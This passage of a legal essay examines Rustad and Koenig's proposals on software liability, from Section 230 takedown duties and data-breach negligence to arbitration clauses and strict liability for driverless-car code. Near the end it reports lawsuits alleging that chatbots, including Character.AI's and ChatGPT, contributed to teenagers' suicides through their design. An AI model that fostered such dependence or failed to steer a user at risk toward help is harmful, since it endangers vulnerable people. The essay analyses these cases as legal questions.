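Rustad and Koenig returned to the subject during the pandemic, when they proposed an exception for health disinformation. Their 2022 article, which Suffolk University lists as "The Case for a Section 230 Notice-and-Takedown Duty", took up the remedy they had proposed 17 years earlier.

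Health disinformation is a harder case for that remedy than defamation. Someone defamed by a post knows about it, can send a notice, and can sue if the service does nothing. A false claim that a vaccine causes infertility may harm thousands of readers without naming any of them, and a reader who fell ill would have to prove that the post led them to refuse the vaccine. The First Amendment is another obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to treat false statements as generally unprotected. Even with an exception to Section 230, therefore, courts could not punish many false health claims.

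As of 2026, Section 230 is still in force and platforms have no general duty to remove material after notice, but Congress has created a narrow one. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including computer-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act, so victims cannot use it to sue a platform that ignores them. The act also lacks the kind of hearing that Rustad and Koenig wanted for people whose posts are removed.

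### Negligent enablement

In their other 2005 proposal, "The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime", Rustad and Koenig argued that a software vendor should be liable when its carelessness makes a third party's computer crime possible.

Suppose a vendor learns that a flaw in its accounting program lets outsiders read customers' files, then ships the program without fixing it. A thief later uses the flaw to copy patients' bank details from a dental clinic and empties some of their accounts. To win a negligence case against the vendor, the patients would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

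Duty is the hardest step because the patients never dealt with the vendor and a criminal stole their records. Their lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a company that sells software to clinics owes some duty of care to the people whose records the clinics keep.

Breach would be easier to prove, since the vendor knew about the security hole and shipped the program anyway. The parties would dispute whether a fix was worth its cost and delay.

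To prove causation, the patients must show that the theft would not have happened without the flaw. If the clinic's password was easy to guess, the thief might have got in anyway. If the vendor released a fix in April and the clinic never installed it, the vendor would blame the clinic. The vendor would also argue that the thief's deliberate crime broke the causal chain between the vendor's carelessness and the loss. The patients have a good answer to this, which is that a security flaw is dangerous because it allows break-ins.

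Finally, the patients must have suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates. They have lost money if the thief emptied their accounts, but they may have lost nothing yet if the thief has only copied their details.

### Pricing care with the Learned Hand formula

In 2007 Rustad and Koenig applied Learned Hand's formula, B < P × L, to companies that hold personal data. They split the probability, P, into the chance that someone takes the data and the chance that a criminal then misuses it. Misuse is less likely after a burglar steals a laptop, probably for the laptop itself, than after a gang breaks into a store's website for the card numbers.

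In a hypothetical example, a retailer holds a million customer records and could encrypt them for $400,000 a year. Without encryption, there is a 4 percent chance each year that someone steals the records and a 50 percent chance that the thieves then use them, so P is 2 percent. If they do, customers lose $30 million, which is L. P × L is $600,000, more than the cost of encryption, so the retailer is negligent if it doesn't encrypt the records.

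This assumes that encryption would prevent the whole loss. If it stopped only half of such thefts, it would save customers an expected $300,000 a year, and the retailer could reasonably decide not to buy it. Auditing every supplier's security might cost $3 million, far more than the harm it could prevent.

The same numbers show why Rustad and Koenig thought liability was necessary. Suppose that each theft would cost the retailer itself $5 million in investigations and lost business. With a 4 percent chance of theft each year, its expected annual loss is $200,000. That is less than encryption would cost, so the retailer saves money by leaving the records unencrypted. If it also had to pay its customers' losses, encryption would be cheaper.

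To estimate the loss, Rustad and Koenig cited surveys that put the cost of a breach at $90 to $305 per lost record, or $4.7 million on average in direct costs. But these figures mostly cover the company's own costs, such as legal fees, call centers and lost customers. L should above all include the harm to the people whose records are lost, which the company has the least reason to count.

They also wanted courts to strike down contract terms that let companies escape this duty. They argued that a skydiver can accept a risk or stay on the ground, but a customer has no control over where a company sends personal data or how well the company protects it.

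### Why courts have resisted

In March 2007 TJX, the owner of TJ Maxx, disclosed that an intruder had compromised 45.6 million card numbers. State and federal laws required companies to tell customers about such breaches, but Rustad and Koenig found none that let customers sue over the careless security itself. Negligence law offered customers little more help, because courts were reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime without a special relationship like that between landlord and tenant. Many courts also refused to compensate people for the risk of identity theft when no theft had yet occurred.

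The economic loss rule can block claims even by people who have lost money. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, states the underlying principle that people owe others a general duty to take reasonable care against physical injury, but no general duty to avoid accidentally causing them purely financial loss. Ordinary negligence law therefore applies if a software flaw makes an infusion pump overdose a patient, but a claim usually fails if a flaw lets a thief empty the patient's bank account, because that loss is purely financial.

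The rule exists partly because financial losses spread. If a faulty update grounds an airline, passengers miss meetings, and hotels and caterers lose business. If everyone affected could sue, a single careless mistake could bankrupt almost any developer. The loss is more contained when money is stolen from a bank account, so the rule is harder to justify for data theft.

Some courts have moved toward Rustad and Koenig's position. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that collected its workers' personal data had a duty to take reasonable care to protect it, and that the economic loss rule did not bar the workers' claim. The employer had required the workers to provide the data, so the decision helps less in a suit against a software vendor that the victim has never heard of.

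### Later views of the duty

Rustad and Koenig warned in 2005 that rampant cybercrime would turn the Internet into a lawless Wild West where it was difficult to do business. In *Liability for Data Injuries* (*University of Illinois Law Review*, 2019), Kesan and Hayes observed that electronic commerce was healthy and that the prediction "misses some marks", but they thought it was right about the lack of trust between consumers and the companies that hold their data.

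Contrary to part of the prediction, online shopping grew enormously without a tort of negligent enablement, which matters for the case for liability. One reason may be that federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, so banks and merchants absorb most of the loss. That limit does little for someone whose Social Security number is stolen.

Kesan and Hayes nevertheless wanted courts to recognize a duty to secure data. They argued that firms systematically underestimate the risk of an attack, and so set P too low in Hand's formula. They also thought courts should stop looking only for financial harm and treat poor data security as an injury to privacy and autonomy. This would avoid the economic loss rule, but a jury would have to put a price on the injury.

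Musser also criticizes the design of the proposed duty. He compares two disasters that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers inserted the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company that could probably have done nothing to stop them. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an apparently untested update that disabled computers around the world. Most current proposals for software liability cover only flaws that an attacker exploits, so Linkos could be held liable but CrowdStrike could not.

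Negligent enablement has the same gap, because it depends on a third party's crime. It would treat Linkos more fairly than the comparison suggests, since a company that had taken reasonable care would not be liable. Musser raises two further problems. Developers cannot always tell whether an attacker could exploit a given bug. And a developer liable only for security holes has a reason to rush out fixes that close minor holes but break the program for its users.

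Musser would instead limit who can sue. A developer would owe a professional's duty of care, like that of a lawyer or an accountant, to people with whom it has a contract or something close to one, and the duty would cover every kind of flaw. In the earlier example, the dental clinic could sue the accounting software's vendor whether a thief or a bad update had caused its losses, but the patients probably could not. Musser's rule is easier to reconcile with the economic loss rule than negligent enablement is, but it would help least the people who never chose the software, including many of the consumers missing from Rustad's database.

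## Software contracts, driverless cars and AI

In the 2010s, Rustad shifted his attention from tort law to the contracts in which people sign away their right to sue over carelessly made software, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Michael Rustad on the Death of Tort Law by Fine Print Contract*.

### The terms of social networks

Many online services require users to take any dispute to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid arbitrator, with no jury and very little chance of an appeal. Rustad, Buckingham and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Predispute Mandatory Arbitration Clauses in Social Media Terms*, examined 157 social networking sites as they stood in late 2011 and early 2012. They took most of the sites from a Wikipedia list and added a few popular ones, such as YouTube and Match.com. For each arbitration clause, they recorded its length, its position in the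 document, how visible it was, and what it told users about costs and rights. Several people coded the terms independently to check that their results agreed.

Rustad and his co-authors found that users typically learned nothing about what arbitration would cost or which rules would apply. The social networking site Gays.com sent disputes to arbitration in Hong Kong, under Hong Kong law. They called such terms "private tort reform" because a company can use them to limit lawsuits without any legislature passing a law.

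*Fundamentally Unfair* (Koenig and Rustad, 2014), the larger study, covered 329 social media providers. Twenty-nine percent of them required arbitration, including 42 percent of the 188 American providers and 13 percent of the 141 foreign ones. Fifty-nine providers named one of the two largest American arbitration companies, both of which publish fairness standards for consumer cases. Koenig and Rustad found that the clauses failed most of these standards.

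Snapchat was their main example. In January 2014 hackers published 4.6 million of its usernames, with partly hidden phone numbers. Users who wanted compensation had already agreed to arbitrate in Los Angeles, to join no class action and to accept at most $1, though the basic filing fee was $250.

Koenig and Rustad also found from the arbitration companies' reports that only a handful of social media users had ever filed a claim. They concluded that the arbitration clauses deter people from claiming. That is plausible when a claim costs 250 times what the user can win, but 71 percent of the providers did not require arbitration. If their users rarely sued either, the better explanation would be that most people lose too little on a free website to bother. The study would have needed to count lawsuits against those providers for comparison.

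The sample also gives a tiny hobby site the same weight as Facebook, so the 29 percent is a share of companies, not users. The lawyer Paul Alan Levy, who heard Rustad and Koenig present related work on 329 sites, called the study fascinating but its definition of the sample "a bit odd".

Few users know what they have accepted. Koenig and Rustad cite a study that tracked the browsing of 45,000 households and found that only one or two in a thousand visitors to a major website read its terms. They say such terms are written at the reading level of a typical college graduate. Rustad returned to the problem in a 2022 article whose title calls for a "New Deal" on the readability of consumer contracts. However, plainer wording would help only the few users who read the terms, and they would still have to accept them or leave the site.

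Rustad and Koenig therefore proposed that Congress follow European law and adopt a "black list" of prohibited clauses and a "grey list" of suspect ones. Their proposal would outlaw arbitration clauses agreed to before any dispute, as well as complete warranty disclaimers, by which a seller refuses to promise that a product works or is safe. In a 2024 article, which Suffolk University lists as "Cancel Carte Blanche for the Information Industries", Rustad proposed turning Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the part on sales of goods, into federal law. At present, a reform of Article 2's warranty rules has to pass in one state legislature after another.

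### Strict liability for vehicle software

Bad contract terms are more serious when the software steers a car than when it runs a social network, where a user may lose some privacy or a little money. In *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, published in a journal issue dated 2022, Rustad (2023) proposed that companies supplying software for driverless vehicles be strictly liable for injuries and deaths caused by dangerously defective code. Carmakers, distributors and retailers would be liable too, and none of them could escape liability by disclaiming warranties or capping damages.

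The ban on disclaimers would change less than it seems to. A carmaker's terms do not bind a pedestrian, who has no contract with the company. Even for buyers, the Uniform Commercial Code already presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is too unfair to enforce. Arbitration is a greater obstacle for a passenger who has accepted a taxi app's terms, and the proposal does not ban it, so the two halves of Rustad's program depend on each other here.

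### One crash under the existing rules

Rustad gives faulty object recognition as an example of what can go wrong, quoting a European Commission paper. Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street where a man is pushing a wardrobe across the road on a trolley. The sensors detect him, but the software labels the shape as a parked trailer and predicts it will stay still. The taxi does not slow down, and it hits the man and breaks his hip.

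His lawyers could first look for a manufacturing defect, a departure from the car's intended design. If the company had accidentally loaded an unfinished test version of the software into this one taxi, the lawyers could prove the defect by comparing it with the rest of the fleet. Liability would then be truly strict. But if every taxi runs the same program and would have made the same mistake, there is no manufacturing defect.

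The complaint would then be about the design. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Rustad thinks this test suits driverless cars badly because few consumers understand how they work. This objection may go too far, since consumers can expect a taxi not to hit a person in plain view without understanding its neural network. Their expectations are less clear for a crash in thick fog.

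Rustad prefers the risk-utility test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. The injured man's lawyers might argue that the car should slow down whenever the software is unsure what it has detected. If this rule would prevent ten serious injuries a year across the fleet and cause two because drivers behind failed to stop, the lawyers would have a strong case. If it would prevent three and cause five, the company would probably win, and the man would receive no compensation for his hip injury.

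Liability for design is therefore much less strict than the proposal's name suggests. Rustad complains that the version of the test in the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement is a retreat to negligence and a variant of Learned Hand's formula. The restatement requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but most states do not. A survey by Connecticut's highest court in the 1990s found that eight states required this proof, sixteen treated an alternative as one factor among several, six did not require one, and three made the defendant prove the product was not defective. Rustad would put the burden of proof on the software designer, which would help the injured man in a close case.

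It would not spare him the cost of experts to explain the software to a jury. A software update that fixed the problem a week after the crash would show that a safer design was possible, but the federal rules of evidence generally bar using later repairs to prove a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

Failure to warn is the least promising claim. The pedestrian never saw a warning, and a passenger with no steering wheel could not have acted on one. Rustad says the theory fits driverless cars poorly, although he suggests a screen of warnings that passengers must acknowledge before the car moves. A failure to fix a known danger, one of the grounds for punitive awards in his 1992 count, could still matter if the company had records of its taxis misreading objects before and kept them on the road.

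### The malfunction doctrine

The man might not be able to find the flaw. Under the malfunction doctrine, he can still prove a defect from the way the product failed. He must show that it malfunctioned during proper use, and that nobody had altered or misused it in a way that probably caused the malfunction. Rustad twice leaves the "not" out of this last requirement, so the plaintiff would have to prove that someone had misused the car. Rustad quotes the rule correctly a page later, and the rest of his argument makes sense only with the correct version.

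The doctrine works best when the failure is obvious. Rustad quotes the law professor Mark Geistfeld's example of a coding error that shuts down a car's operating system and causes the car to crash. The plaintiff does not have to find the error, because a car whose software has shut down is plainly not working.

The case of the misread wardrobe is harder. The company could say that nothing malfunctioned, since its software ran normally and made one of the rare mistakes that any recognition system makes. It could also blame a sensor knocked out of line in an earlier scrape. A court could answer that driverless cars do not ordinarily hit people in plain view unless something is wrong with them. Rustad also quotes David Vladeck, another law professor, who would infer a defect from an unexplained accident even when there is strong evidence that there was none. That would compensate the man, but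 it comes close to making the company pay for every crash its cars cause.

### Why the maker should pay

Rustad supports strict liability mainly because he thinks the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, the "least cost avoider". Unlike a passenger, the software's designer can inspect and correct the code. This is a convincing reason to make a company bear the loss rather than the passenger, but it does not settle which company should pay. Rustad treats the carmaker as the least cost avoider in some passages and the software designer in others. If a supplier's recognition program works well with one sensor but the carmaker fits a cheaper one, the carmaker could have prevented a resulting crash more easily than the supplier. Making both companies liable to the victim would at least leave them to resolve that dispute between themselves.

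He also argues that a manufacturer can spread the loss. If defects in 100,000 cars cause $20 million of injuries, the maker can cover them by adding $200 to the price of each car, whereas a victim who bears the loss alone might lose a house. Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove that a company whose records they have never seen was careless.

The last reason is safer design. Rustad repeats Lambert's line about the fence and the ambulance, and says lawsuits helped bring about padded dashboards, stronger roofs and air bags. Federal safety standards arrived in the same decades, so it is impossible to tell from the improvement in cars alone how much lawsuits contributed. He acknowledges that courts in New Mexico doubted whether strict liability makes manufacturers more careful.

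He also expects companies to debug more, add missing checks and correct faulty logic, precautions that fit ordinary programs better than AI. A recognition system learns from examples, and it may misread a wardrobe because its training data contained too few people moving furniture. There may then be no faulty line of code to correct. Liability could still push the company to collect better data or slow its cars, but a court would find it harder to decide how much of either was enough.

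### The objections

The most serious objection in the article is that liability could be so heavy that companies stop developing driverless cars and insurers refuse to cover them. Rustad raises this objection twice and never answers it directly, but it can largely be answered. As he states it, the objection assumes that the manufacturer would pay for every accident its vehicle caused, but under his proposal it would pay only if there was a defect. Shifting costs to the manufacturer also relieves whoever pays them now. If drivers' insurance now pays $1,000 a year per car for injuries to other people, and a driverless car would cause $400 of such injuries, the manufacturer could pass the full $400 on to the owner, who would still save money.

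That answer works less well for small suppliers. A company that earns $50 per car from a program that reads lane markings could face a judgment larger than everything it has ever earned. It would need insurance or a carmaker willing to cover the loss, and some suppliers might leave the business.

Another objection is that software is not a product. Courts had mostly treated it as a service or an intangible and applied contract law, and the sources Rustad cites had found no decision holding a software vendor strictly liable. He replies that this is changing as code moves into machinery. The question hardly arises for the carmaker, because a car is a product whatever runs it. Rustad describes a 2020 case in which the powered door of a Tesla caught a child's finger and rescuers took two hours to cut her free. The court let the design claim proceed without any special theory about software. The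 new part of the proposal is that the victim could also sue the company that wrote the code.

The software industry also complains that customers misuse and modify its products. Rustad answers that the typical passenger will not understand the software or change its settings, and that nobody can accept a risk without knowing what it is. His answer applies to a car that drives itself for the whole trip, but many cars on sale only assist the driver. On the industry's scale from 0 to 5, a Level 2 car steers and brakes while the human watches the road, and a Level 4 car needs no human driver within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city.

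The 2016 death of a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, shows the difficulty. Investigators blamed a truck driver's failure to give way, the Tesla driver's inattention, and a design that let him stay inattentive for long periods. Rustad thinks a court would probably hold the Tesla driver's disregard of instructions against him. But a company that promotes a system's ability to drive should expect people to stop watching the road, and products liability already requires manufacturers to anticipate foreseeable misuse.

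### Human error and the forecast

Rustad opens by claiming that human error causes 94 percent of car accidents. The figure comes from a federal study of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, which recorded the last failure before each crash. If a driver runs a stop sign hidden behind branches, the last failure may be the driver's, but trimming the tree would also have prevented the crash. Rustad quotes the agency's definition of this last failure in a footnote but ignores it in the text. The figure also doesn't show how many crashes driverless cars would prevent, because software makes mistakes too.

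He also cites a website's figures of 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for human drivers, with milder injuries in the self-driving crashes. The comparison may make self-driving cars look worse than they are, because California requires companies testing them to report any collision that damages property, while drivers often don't report minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

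Rustad again used counts as evidence, this time about software. Companies testing cars in California reported 3,696 disengagements in 2020, occasions when a human had to take over. From the stated reasons, he concluded that defective software design caused most disengagements and accidents. The reports support a weaker claim. Some of one company's 114 disengagements happened because the car kept to the posted speed when the surrounding traffic did not, which is awkward on a freeway but not obviously a defect. A takeover is also not an accident, and may well have prevented one. Rustad also describes at length a study of 499 bugs in two driverless systems, which found that bugs with explicit safety or security symptoms were very infrequent.

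Rustad predicted that fully autonomous vehicles were decades from full deployment. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by 2025 it was running such services in several American cities. These taxis are Level 4 vehicles, which work only in chosen areas, so his prediction could still prove right for vehicles without that limit. But liability for hitting a pedestrian is already an issue with driverless taxis, and the rule Rustad proposed would apply to them as well as to cars that can drive anywhere.

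### Smart devices and AI products

Rustad and Koenig had extended the argument beyond cars in two short pieces on the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects connected to the Internet. One appeared in the *Harvard Law Record* in November 2016. The other, which called for products liability to cover such devices, appeared in a Minnesota trial lawyers' magazine in May 2017. Rustad returned to the subject in a 2024 article with Layth Hert, "Global Product Liability for Dumb 'Smart' Home Devices". The driverless car article explains that a failed program used to mean restarting a computer, but failures in connected devices can injure people. It cites a researcher at a government workshop who described hacking two insulin pumps so that they stopped delivering medicine. Because such injuries are physical, the economic loss rule that blocks many claims over stolen data would not apply.

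American courts have also had to decide whether AI software can be a product when it is not part of a machine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California, claiming among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

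The rules that Rustad applied to cars work differently for chatbots. A warning could be useful, because a parent who reads it can take the chatbot away. The malfunction doctrine is less helpful, since a chatbot that gives a harmful answer may be working as usual. The plaintiffs' best argument is probably about design, for example that the program should have ended conversations about suicide and directed the user to help. A court weighing the risks and benefits of that design choice would ask much the same question as in a negligence case, whatever the claim was called.

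The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Companies cannot exclude their liability by contract, and courts must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use causes the damage, unless the company proves otherwise. On these points the directive resembles Rustad's proposal for cars. But it generally lets a company avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and developers of AI systems are likely to use this defense often.
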